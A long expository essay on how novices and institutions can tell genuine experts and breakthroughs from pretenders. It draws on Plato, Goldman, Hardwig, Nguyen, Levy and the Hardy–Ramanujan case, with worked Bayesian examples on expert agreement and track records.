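# How Novices and Institutions Identify Genuine Experts and Breakthroughs

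## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

People who know little about a subject often have to choose between others who know more, or who claim to. A patient hears one surgeon recommend an operation and another advise against it. A juror listens to two forensic scientists who contradict each other, and a newspaper editor with no training in physics has to decide whether a claimed discovery belongs on the front page. Plato raised this problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates concludes that someone who is not a doctor could not tell a real doctor from a pretender.

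The argument starts from a proposal by Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, that the virtue of temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. Critias thinks that whoever has it can tell what he and other people know and do not know. Socrates replies (170a–e) that medicine differs from every other science through its subject, which is health and disease. Someone who understood only knowledge in general might notice that a person knows something, but not that what he knows is medicine. Socrates then argues (171a–c) that testing a doctor as a doctor means checking whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right. Only a person with medical knowledge can do that, so only a doctor can pick out a doctor.

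Critias agrees at every step and concedes the one about treatment in a couple of words. He could have pointed out that a patient who knows no medicine can usually tell whether his headache has gone. Earlier, in the opening scene of *Charmides, or On Temperance* (trans. Tsouna, 2022), Critias suggests that Socrates pretend to know a remedy for the headaches of Critias's young cousin Charmides. Charmides asks what the remedy is and offers to write it down, but does not ask how Socrates came to know it.

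### Two experts who disagree

Much of the modern discussion takes its terms from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which describes the "novice/2-expert problem". A layperson faces two self-described experts who contradict each other, and he wants to know whether he can be justified in trusting one more than the other, and on what basis. He lacks the time, money or ability to learn the subject before he must decide. He also has no opinions about it that he would rely on, so he cannot compare the experts' views with his own, as scientists do with their colleagues. Goldman calls the two "putative" experts because, for all the novice knows, neither is a real one.

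Ordinary trust does not help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other, because he cannot believe both. This is so even if, as the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold, people may accept what a stranger tells them unless they have some reason not to. The novice has to find out something about the experts themselves. A juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position. She did not see the crime, but she can learn whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can learn anything comparable about, say, two epidemiologists.

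### Being an expert and having the name of one

Goldman considers only intellectual expertise, setting aside the skills of violinists and billiards players. He defines an expert in a field as someone who holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do. An expert must also know a substantial body of truths, because in a field where nearly everybody is badly wrong, a person could beat the majority just by avoiding two or three popular mistakes. Goldman concedes that this threshold is very vague. Finally, an expert must be able to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. Goldman allows a weaker sense of the word for someone who knows the evidence and the literature thoroughly but gets the main questions of the field largely wrong.

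In his chapter *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann gives a counterexample to definitions of this type. He imagines Max, who knows no higher mathematics but is close friends with Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any mathematical question Max has. Max can therefore reach true answers across the whole subject, but he is plainly not an expert mathematician. Grundmann instead defines expertise by the evidence a person has and her skill in reasoning from it. He seems right about what "expert" means, but the distinction matters less to a novice, who would do about as well asking Max as asking Andrew, as long as the two stay friends.

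Goldman and Grundmann both separate being an expert from having the reputation of one. Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if many people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are an expert. Grundmann adds that reputation is neither necessary for expertise, since some geniuses go unrecognised, nor sufficient for it, since some reputed experts are charlatans. Others think that expertise consists in social recognition. Miranda Vilchis (2025) objects in *Expertise Explained* that, on this view, a surgeon whom half the town believes in and half does not would be both an expert and a non-expert. The view would also leave the novice with no problem to solve, because he could identify experts just by looking up their reputations.

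### What the novice can check

Novices cannot check most of what experts say. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices cannot find out for themselves whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. They may not understand the words of an esoteric statement, or they may understand them and still be unable to tell whether it is true. The same statement can change from one kind to the other, because the distinction depends on what a person is in a position to check. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to check by looking up.

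The ground truth is the correct answer used to score a judgment. If a mechanic says a car will not last the month, the owner will have the ground truth by the end of the month.

Meta-expertise is the ability to recognise who is an expert, whether or not you are one yourself. A theatre nurse who has never operated may know which surgeon she wants for her mother. The science of science that Critias proposed would have been meta-expertise without any other knowledge, and Socrates argues that someone who had only this could not tell who the doctors are.

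Two further ideas come from probability. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The mathematician G. H. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, has a good example. Suppose an Archbishop of Canterbury professes his faith to one listener and privately denies it to somebody else. The denial is probably the true statement, since an archbishop has excellent reasons to profess belief whether he holds it or not, and hardly any reason to deny it unless he means it. For an expert X who asserts a claim H, the ratio is

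P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false).

If X would assert H 80% of the time when H is true and 20% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. A novice who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1 in favor of H after hearing X assert it.

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, how much further the novice should move toward X's view depends on whether the two opinions are conditionally independent. This means they are linked only because both experts respond to the truth, and not because one copies the other or both copy a third. Two friends who recommend a restaurant give you two reasons to go if they ate there on different nights, but only one if one friend is repeating the other.

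Goldman works this out with Bayes's rule. The ratio for the two experts together is X's ratio multiplied by a second factor, which is the probability that Y asserts H when X does and H is true, divided by the probability that Y asserts H when X does and H is false. If X's ratio is 4 and Y is equally good and fully independent, the second factor is also 4 and the joint ratio is 16. If Y is just as likely to follow X in error as in truth, the factor is 1 and the joint ratio stays at 4. Y's agreement then adds no evidence, as when someone consults Andrew and then asks Max for a second opinion. This can happen even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. If Y is at all more likely to follow X when X is right, his agreement adds some evidence, even if he is not fully independent.

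### A claim, a person, a breakthrough

A judge may want to know whether a claim is true, whether a person is an expert, or whether a new piece of work is a breakthrough. These questions are easy to confuse, but a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Competent doctors misdiagnose some patients and quacks get some right, so whether a claim proves true is only weak evidence about the person who made it. Alfred Wegener, a climate scientist, argued early in the twentieth century that the continents move. Geologists mocked him, but about twenty years after his death, the study of ancient magnetism in rocks confirmed his claim. Miranda Vilchis concludes that Wegener was an expert on continental drift. The later evidence directly established that his claim was true, but his expertise does not quite follow on Goldman's definition, which requires a substantial body of true beliefs rather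 than a single one, however important.

A judge can also assess the person first and use that to assess the claims. Hardy did this in 1913, when an unknown Indian, Srinivasa Ramanujan, sent him a long list of mathematical results at Cambridge. Hardy could not quickly settle all of them, and he asked himself what sort of man could have sent them. He ruled out a charlatan because "great mathematicians are commoner than humbugs of such incredible skill". A genius or a sufficiently brilliant fraud would have written such a letter, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations was close to 1, and Hardy chose between them by which is more common. However, he needed a great deal of mathematics, which a novice would lack, to see how hard the formulas would have been to fake.

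Deciding whether something is a breakthrough is even harder. A correct result by a competent author may still change nothing. A breakthrough has to be new, and other people have to be able to build on it, which depends partly on what they go on to do. A result's importance is therefore often not yet settled when it is published, so even fellow experts cannot know it. Knowing that the author is an expert helps only a little, because most of what experts produce is sound but not a breakthrough.

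### Accepting the bad and rejecting the good

In each of these tasks, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. He can accept something bad, as *The Lancet* did when it published Andrew Wakefield's research linking vaccines to autism. Wakefield had medical credentials and, for a time, the recognition of his peers, and Miranda Vilchis uses him as the standard case of a recognised expert whose work was fraudulent. The judge can also reject something good, as the geologists did with Wegener. *Expertise and Society* likens the person wrongly rejected to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth who told the truth but whom nobody believed.

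A judge can avoid ever being fooled by rejecting everyone, or avoid ever missing a good candidate by accepting everyone. Any real judge has to risk both errors, and the tradeoff is worst when good candidates are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 candidates are outstanding, and that a judge is right 90% of the time about both the outstanding and the ordinary. He accepts 9 of the 10 outstanding candidates, but also 99 of the 990 ordinary ones, so 11 of every 12 candidates he accepts are mistakes. He can raise his standard until few ordinary candidates get through, but unless he also gets better at telling the two groups apart, he will reject more of the outstanding ones.

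Accepting a fraud is also easier to discover than rejecting a genuine expert. A fraud who is accepted keeps practising or publishing, which gives his colleagues more chances to catch him, while an expert whom everyone rejects may give up. Wegener's case is famous because other people later found evidence for continental drift, but we can't count the similar cases in which the evidence was never found.

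### What a weak chess player can see

Grundmann classes chess players as experts at doing something, whereas a scientist is an expert at judging. Chess is still a convenient example, because a beginner can understand the result but almost nothing else. Suppose a weak player is watching two masters, and on move 20 White gives up a knight. The weak player cannot tell whether this is a winning idea or a blunder, and if two commentators disagree about it, he faces the novice/2-expert problem. When Black resigns an hour later, the weak player knows who won as surely as any grandmaster does.

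A single game is weak evidence of who the better player is. If the stronger of the two wins 60% of their games (leaving draws aside), one win by White gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, in favour of White being the stronger. If White wins a ten-game match 8 to 2, the six surplus wins raise the ratio to 1.5⁶, or about 11. The weak player then has a fairly good reason to think White is the better player, even though he still does not understand the knight move.

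The novice has judged only the player. White may have won the first game despite the knight move, because Black made a worse mistake later. And if the sacrifice was a new idea that will change how masters play the opening, the novice couldn't learn that from the score. He also needs a result he can read. Goldman thinks plenty of expert work does produce one. For example, someone who has no idea how to fix an air-conditioning system can see that it is running again.

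The main answers to the problem disagree about how well a novice can choose an expert, and about what he should use when there are no known results to judge by. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Goldman argues against, holds that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, which comes close to saying that a novice cannot choose well at all. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes choose with good reason by using five indirect signs: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by meta-experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Another answer is to judge by results alone, scoring each candidate's past answers or predictions against what turned out to be true. Where nobody knows the true answers, a judge might instead infer who is reliable from the pattern of agreement among the candidates. Or the novice can leave the choice to institutions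 in which experts judge one another, such as journals that use peer review.

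## The case that novices cannot tell who is expert

The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Goldman argues against, claims in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that laypeople are usually right to defer to experts. He argues that someone who insists on working everything out for himself will end up with cruder beliefs than someone who defers. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding, but he admits that he doesn't have the evidence for either.

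On Hardwig's account, a layperson B rationally believes a claim when B has good reasons to think that an expert A has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the research himself and usually could not do it. He can't assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational, but the same handicaps make it hard for B to check that A is an expert. Hardwig says he might catch a few quacks by asking the right questions, but only the obvious ones. To find out whether a doctor he suspects is incompetent really is, he would generally need to know what doctors know. Socrates reached a very similar conclusion in *Charmides*.

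A layperson needs good reasons to think someone is an expert but is badly placed to get them. Hardwig suggests asking other experts for referrals. A patient can ask several physicians about the local cardiologists, and someone curious about the mass media can ask a political science department who has done the best work. He admits that this only extends the patient's reliance on experts, since the patient now has to trust the physicians. Hardwig also grants that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding between them. The layperson must then suspend belief or, if that isn't possible, choose on an "admittedly nonrational basis".

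The word "blind" comes from Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). Goldman points out that the paper first calls trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualifier. The weaker wording fits Hardwig's 1985 argument better, because he allows that a layperson can rationally refuse to believe an expert who is lying, is covering for colleagues or has a stake in the outcome. He also thinks a patient who picks the lesser of two real experts still does better than one who diagnoses himself.

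Experts are in much the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events on film to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimentalists could not have revised the theory, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. If relying on others without having their evidence is blind, then so is most of modern science, which seems to work rather well. But the physicists can catch some of one another's mistakes, which B can't do.

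### Fields with nothing for an outsider to check

Some experts are much easier to check than others. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an average adult can judge. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by asking him to hit a target. Few people can follow what an aeronautical engineer says, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the discipline as a whole and therefore the licences it gives its members.

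In a "subtle" field, telling good work from bad takes expertise. Nguyen suggests number theory as an example, because he could not distinguish a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and an outsider can tell whether a reactor works, so he has some reason to trust the particle physicists. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a "cognitive island". He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely candidates, and perhaps philosophy. Other fields may come close for a while, and he calls these "cognitive swamps". His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found its products very hard to check.

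The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless as advisers, because non-experts can't recognise them and experts don't need their advice. Nguyen accepts this for complete novices in fields where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, but points out that most people who want advice are somewhere between novice and expert. A trained musician often asks other musicians which records to buy. Someone who is reliable about most moral questions but knows he is clumsy about race can defer on that subject to a friend whose judgment he has found sound on others.

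A partial expert can even recognise someone better than himself if he judges people by their arguments. If he judged them only by whether they agreed with him, every disagreement would count against them. Nguyen gives the example of a student whose adviser keeps challenging his views. The student thinks the new arguments over, usually finds them better than his own, and changes his mind. He is still using his own judgment, but because the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, he has reason to think the adviser knows more.

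All of this depends on the judge being roughly right to begin with. Nguyen gives the example of a racist who chooses a more fanatical racist as his moral adviser and becomes more convinced of his racism. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Even a diligent, sincere judge can fall into one if he is wrong about most things in a field where nothing outside his own opinions can correct him.

### Giving up on the problem

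Nguyen thinks novices can still identify experts in fields that are not islands. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, at least about disputes that have gone on for some time. He accepts that Goldman's five signs separate reliable experts from unreliable ones, but argues that using them to justify trusting one side over the other takes expertise that novices lack.

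To weigh a consensus among experts, a novice has to find out how independent its members are. But good scientists constantly depend on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drops whole lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. How much of this dependence is healthy varies between fields and even between subfields, and Levy thinks only insiders can tell. So when climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of groupthink, a novice can't settle the question by counting how many scientists agree.

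Levy raises a similar problem for track records. If your new brake pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed them. To find out whether he replaces too many, you would want a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Levy also argues that when a track record is clear, people use it and the dispute ends. The disputes that persist are mostly those in which the record is obscure or one side has worked to obscure it, so a clear record tends to be missing when a novice most needs one.

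Experts engage in "epistemic trespassing" when they pass judgment on questions outside their own field. An authority on how viruses evolve, for example, may have no special competence to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Philosophers generally treat such judgments as unreliable. Levy argues that novices who decide between two climatologists are doing the same thing with even less knowledge, so they should distrust their own verdicts.

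Levy argues that people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities trusts the people they employ, while someone with faith in other institutions trusts different people. Checking credentials more carefully will not help a person who started with the wrong institutions. Levy would therefore try to improve what novices choose from instead of teaching them to choose. When towns grew too large for buyers to know the sellers, societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants equivalents for knowledge that would give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts more visible than charlatans.

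Whoever builds these mechanisms has to know which sources are reliable, and legislators are novices about most subjects too. Levy worries about giving such power to governments and corporations, but he doesn't explain how they would identify the experts. His standard is also higher than many novices need. He asks whether the signs can justify saying that one group trusts well and another badly, whereas a patient choosing between two surgeons only needs a sign that is somewhat more common among good surgeons. Levy shows that the signs are weak and easy to fake in bitter public disputes, but a weak sign can still have a likelihood ratio above 1. Debating skill may be an exception, since he expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts who debate poorly. If so, a novice who relied on it would do worse than chance.

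### The buyer's version

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in his essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that a buyer who can't distinguish experts from pretenders can't reliably purchase expertise, however much he spends. He gives the example of Louis XV of France, one of the richest people in the world, who died of smallpox at about the time an English farmer was protecting his family by infecting them with cowpox. The king could easily have afforded the farmer's knowledge, but plenty of healers would have gladly sold him protection against smallpox, and he had no way to tell whose methods worked.

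Suppose one applicant in twenty is a genuine expert and the buyer can't tell which. He will hire an expert 5% of the time. Doubling the salary helps only if it raises the share of experts among the applicants, and it could well lower it. Hiring all twenty doesn't solve the problem either, because they will give him conflicting advice and he will again have to choose between them.

### Weak performers as judges

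Psychologists have tested whether people who are bad at something can see that others are better. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) gave students a grammar test. Some weeks later, they invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters and asked them to grade several other students' tests, which ranged from poor to good. The weaker students graded less accurately than the stronger ones. Even after seeing better work than their own, the weaker students did not lower their opinion of how they had done.

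Dunning and Jeremy Cone later studied what they call the "Cassandra quandary", the difficulty of recognising people who know more than you do. Participants who judged other people's performance from their answers were better at spotting the poor performers than the outstanding ones. A plausible explanation is that poor performers get easy questions wrong, which most judges notice, while outstanding performers do better than others on hard questions, which the judges often get wrong themselves.

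Some simple arithmetic shows how bad this can get. Suppose a judge marks a true/false test using his own answers as the key. If he is right on a fraction p of the questions, a candidate is right on a fraction q, and their mistakes are independent, then the expected grade is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. Here are the grades he would give to a strong candidate, who is right 90% of the time, and a mediocre one, who is right 60% of the time:

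| Judge's own accuracy | Grade for the strong candidate | Grade for the mediocre candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

For the judge who is right 60% of the time, a real gap of 30 points between two candidates shrinks to 6, which he would easily miss on a test of twenty questions. He would also give full marks to an exact copy of himself and only 60% to a perfect candidate. The judge who is right 40% of the time prefers the worse candidate, which is a small-scale version of Nguyen's echo chamber. AI models face the same difficulty when they grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves.

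Critics have argued that the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that weak performers overrate themselves most, is largely a statistical artefact. Test scores are noisy, so the bottom quarter includes some people who were unlucky, whose self-estimates will look too high. Most people also rate themselves above average. Together, these can produce the pattern even if weak and strong performers judge their own ability equally well.

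This criticism mostly does not apply to the grading result, which compares the grades a student gave other people with their actual scores. Bad luck on her own test does not make her a worse grader. If luck put some good students in the bottom quarter, it should have narrowed the difference between the two groups. The criticism applies slightly more to the Cassandra experiments, because people who guess cautiously, near the middle of the scale, will underrate the best performers. But they will overrate the worst performers by just as much, so caution alone would not explain why the best are harder to spot.

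A bigger limitation is that these judges were not novices in Goldman's sense, because they relied on their own opinions about the questions. The experiments are good evidence that weak judges do badly when they assess the answers themselves, but they provide little evidence about judges who go by reputations or results instead.

### Hardy and Ramanujan

Hardy's recognition of Ramanujan is a problem for the view that only equals or superiors can recognise an expert. Hardy recognised Ramanujan's natural talent from a letter, after other English mathematicians Ramanujan wrote to had not responded, and later rated it far above his own. The work he was judging included number theory, among other subjects, which is one of Nguyen's subtle fields, and the results mostly came without proofs. Grundmann uses Ramanujan as an example of an expert who could reach correct answers without being able to show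 why, so a judge who looked for proofs would have turned him down.

Hardy judged Ramanujan's letter much as the man in Nguyen's example judges the friend he defers to about race. Hardy already knew some of the results in the letter and could prove others with effort, so he could tell that Ramanujan was very good at the mathematics they both understood. He then trusted Ramanujan on the formulas he could not work out himself. A judge can assess someone more skilled than himself this way, as long as they share enough knowledge for him to test that person.

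Hardy was well below Ramanujan, but as one of the leading mathematicians in England he shared far more of Ramanujan's expertise than a patient shares of a surgeon's. His success shows that a very good judge can recognise someone far better than himself. It gives no support to the idea that novices can do the same. Even for near-peers it is only one success, chosen because it became famous, and the mathematicians who didn't respond to Ramanujan were also far closer to his level than any layperson was. They may have failed to see how good the work was, or they may have barely looked at it, since eminent people get a lot of strange letters and recognising a genius in one of them takes time as well as ability.

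A person with less mathematics could still have checked a few things. One of the formulas that defeated Hardy was

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · e^(2π/5).

A clerk with a table of logarithms could have worked out both sides of the formula and found that each comes to about 0.998136. That would have been good evidence that the formula was true, and some evidence that its author was not a crank. But the clerk would not have learned whether the formula was new, or whether any competent mathematician could have written it down.

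### What the sceptic has to concede

The strongest sceptical claim, that a novice never has a good reason to prefer one expert to another, is false if there is any exoteric evidence. Someone whose mechanic gets the car running has a reason to go back to him. The sceptic can't easily limit this to mechanics, because of the links Nguyen describes. If working reactors are evidence for nuclear engineers, they are also some evidence for the physicists the engineers rely on, and for the degrees those physicists award. Hardwig has already conceded something, since a layperson who discovers that an expert has been lying is no longer trusting blindly.

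The sceptic then has to argue about how much evidence there is in a particular field, and he still has good arguments. Grundmann thinks checking predictions is useful but has "very tight limitations". History, mathematics and philosophy mostly don't make predictions, and many scientific predictions are tested in laboratories whose results a layperson could not interpret. Levy's example of the mechanic shows that even a visible result may be evidence about something other than what the customer cares about.

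Louis XV was better off than Wentworth's example suggests. Without any medical knowledge, he could have paid for a trial of cowpox and counted how many people later caught smallpox. He would have struggled to decide which remedies to try, because there were a great many and each trial would have taken time. A buyer with money can make up for his lack of expertise by paying for tests, provided he can judge the results and there are few enough candidates to test. He is much worse off if he has to guess which of a thousand odd ideas to test, or if he is buying moral advice.

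## The case for relying on indirect signs of expertise

Unlike a king who can pay to have a remedy tested, a juror has to reach a verdict using only what the two forensic scientists told her in court. Goldman thinks she can still have good reasons to trust one of them over the other. He agrees with Hardwig that novices usually lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion. But he says Hardwig pays too little attention to the possibility that novices may have their own reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's.

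Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five signs, but a juror can't leave the courtroom to collect them. Most novices have to rely on the other four: the experts' arguments, agreement, credentials and interests.

### Watching two experts argue

A novice who hears two experts debate could try to judge their arguments directly. If he has good reason to believe the premises and that they support the conclusion, he has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. Novices rarely have this, because many of the premises are esoteric, and when one expert claims that her evidence strongly supports her conclusion, the other usually denies it.

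A novice who can't judge the arguments could instead judge the people making them. Suppose that whenever Dr Brown offers evidence, Dr Adams offers a rebuttal, but Brown never rebuts Adams's evidence. The novice can't tell whether Adams's rebuttals are good, but he can see that she made them and that Brown made none. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority" and thinks it is some evidence that Adams knows more. A novice who relies on it has indirect argumentative justification. He infers that Adams has more expertise, because that best explains how the debate went, and then that her conclusion is more likely to be true. Either inference can be wrong, since Adams may have won for some other reason, and the better expert may be mistaken on this question.

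Goldman looks at whether an expert answered an objection, even with a stammer, and not merely at debating skill. He allows that quick, smooth replies may show that an expert has met the objections before, but he considers them much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can be smooth without knowing anything. Scott Brewer, whose work on expert witnesses Goldman cites, warns that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

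A novice probably cannot tell a true rebuttal from one that is merely the right sort of reply. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines someone who denies evolution, claiming that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he hasn't answered. But suppose he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles and so could not belong in the series. Anderson says a layperson would recognise this as the right sort of reply without knowing whether it was true. The reply is false, and the denier could have made it up on the spot.

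A novice learns more when an expert fails to answer an objection than when the expert answers it, because a fluent fraud can always say something. An expert with no reply to an obvious objection probably has a weak case. Fluent answers can also mislead when AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge.

### Counting the experts who agree

The novice can also ask what other experts think. American courts have long done something similar. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test required that the principle behind scientific testimony be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria for judges to weigh, along with peer review and publication.

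A novice can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much agreement between experts should raise his confidence in a claim. If expert X would assert a claim H with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, his assertion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a second expert, Y, is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement leaves the novice at 80%. If Y is instead as reliable as X and conditionally independent of him, the combined ratio is (0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2), or 16, and the novice's confidence rises to 16 ÷ 17, or about 94%.

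Most colleagues are somewhere in between. Suppose Y copies X half the time and otherwise judges independently, with the same accuracy as X. When X asserts H, Y will agree 90% of the time if H is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Y's agreement therefore multiplies the odds of H by 1.5.

| Who asserts H | Odds in favour of H | Novice's belief |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| X and a follower | 4 to 1 | 80% |
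| X and a colleague who copies him half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| X and one independent expert | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| X and two independent experts | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Goldman gives the algebra without these figures. He uses the result to argue against Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's model of consensus, which gives some positive weight to everyone whose opinion is better than random. If a guru had a thousand disciples who believed whatever he believed, the model would count his opinion a thousand and one times.

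He describes two ways Y's agreement can add support for H. Y may have reached H without X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for problems X had missed, and found none that held up. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe a similar case, using the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between partial and complete dependence. Two specialists come to believe the same claim after reading the same new book. Each depends on the book but also draws on her own expertise, so a novice has more reason to believe the claim after hearing both than after hearing only one.

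This partly answers Levy's objection that novices can't tell how much scientists depend on one another. Novices usually can't, but when nearly everyone agrees, they may not need to know precisely. If ten colleagues each copied X half the time, as in the table, and all ten agreed with him, the novice's belief should rise above 99%. The argument would fail if the colleagues all made the same mistake for some other reason, such as using the same faulty instrument. AI models with similar training can share errors in the same way.

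Counting experts is much less useful when they disagree, as they usually do in a dispute that worries a novice. Suppose twenty experts assert H but all of them echo one leader, while three independent experts deny it. The twenty together count for 4 to 1 in favour and the three for 64 to 1 against, so the novice should think H only about 6% likely. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement. But the novice has to find out which side depends more on its leaders, and each side in a bitter dispute tends to say that the other does.

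The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume that they don't. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, and that novices can know this. He seems right, but that means a novice can learn rather little from a 60–40 split among experts.

### A follower who chooses well

Goldman's argument depends on the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing to the opinion it depends on. Alves and Posselt report that Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly both accept something like this principle, although they are on opposite sides of the debate about how to respond to disagreement. David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls it the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general. He thinks that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate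 assumption, and that his examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Coady offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

The algebra correctly shows that Y's agreement adds no evidence if he is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. But it is doubtful that every blind follower is like this. A follower has to decide whom to follow, and if he is good at that, his choice is evidence about X.

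Suppose a novice thinks X is equally likely to be a good expert, who asserts H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, or a fraud who is no better than a coin flip. X's assertion of H then raises the novice's confidence in H from 50% to only 65%. He then learns that a nurse who works with X believes everything X says. If the nurse would believe 90% of good experts but only 30% of frauds, the novice should now be 75% sure that X is good and about 73% sure that H is true. The nurse knows nothing about H except what X says, but her agreement still raises the novice's confidence because she has meta-expertise.

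A thousand such nurses could at most convince the novice that X is a good expert, which would leave him 80% confident. One more good, independent expert who agreed with X would raise that to 94%. So Coady is right that the principle has exceptions, but the guru with a thousand disciples isn't one of them unless the disciples had some skill in choosing gurus.

They must also have chosen independently. Coady himself uses economists' work on information cascades to show what is true in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people follow those who chose before them, even against their own evidence. A tourist picks the fuller of two restaurants, the next tourist does the same, and eventually a full dining room reflects the judgment of the first two or three customers.

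### Credentials

Novices can also look at how others have appraised an expert, as shown by degrees, licences and job titles. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement. Examiners certify a student when they are satisfied that she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows what they regard as the basic facts. Her certificate is therefore good evidence that she agrees with her examiners, but it is evidence of expertise only if they are experts themselves. A diploma from a strict astrology school, for example, would show only that its holder knew a lot about astrology.

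Goldman's more serious example is the mental health profession. The profession put great weight on credentials, but he cites a critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that cast much doubt on whether its members had real expertise.

Credentials are more useful when the novice can check the experts whose judgment they ultimately rest on. If he knows from results that certain engineers are good, he can infer that their students are probably good too, and he can ask those engineers about others. Some experts teach badly or pass nearly everybody, so it helps to learn about the training as well.

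A fraud can forge a degree, or rely on a real one in another subject if the audience doesn't notice the difference. Checking degrees will expose some frauds, but it won't help a patient choose between two licensed surgeons, because both have medical degrees.

### Experts with something to gain

Goldman says that if only one of two experts has an obvious reason to mislead, and a novice knows nothing else about them, the novice should trust the other. Information about such motives is often easier to get than anything else about an expert. An expert can also be biased without lying. A witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly has a financial interest in testifying strongly, and that can affect what she sincerely believes.

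Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the analyses sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. The gap may exaggerate the bias, because a company might pay only for analyses of drugs it expects to do well. A reader of a favourable report doesn't know whether its conclusion reflects the drug's merits or the analyst's bias.

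Experts can hide who pays them, or falsely accuse a rival of being paid to take a position. A novice will find it even harder to detect an interest that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually tell outsiders that their evidence is stronger than it is. Consulting more researchers in the field will not help, and neither will checking their credentials, since people with the same bias awarded those credentials.

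Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that philosophers have largely neglected what he calls "strategic expertise contexts", in which one person is an expert and the other isn't, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give the non-expert some reason for doubt. When philosophers discuss testimony, they usually imagine someone like a stranger giving directions, who has no special knowledge and no reason to mislead. Guerrero thinks strategic expertise contexts make up much of modern life. His examples include a mechanic who finds something else wrong with the car, a scientist who wants a grant, and a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was no one's fault.

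An expert is more likely to know the truth, but it is harder for a novice to notice when she says something implausible, or to check it with anyone who isn't another expert. Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher whom Guerrero quotes, holds that a person should accept an expert's judgment over his own as long as he has good reason to trust her sincerity. Guerrero asks what a novice should do if he has no such reason, or if every expert he could consult has something to gain. Goldman's rule that a novice should prefer the expert without a conflict of interest doesn't help when all of them have one.

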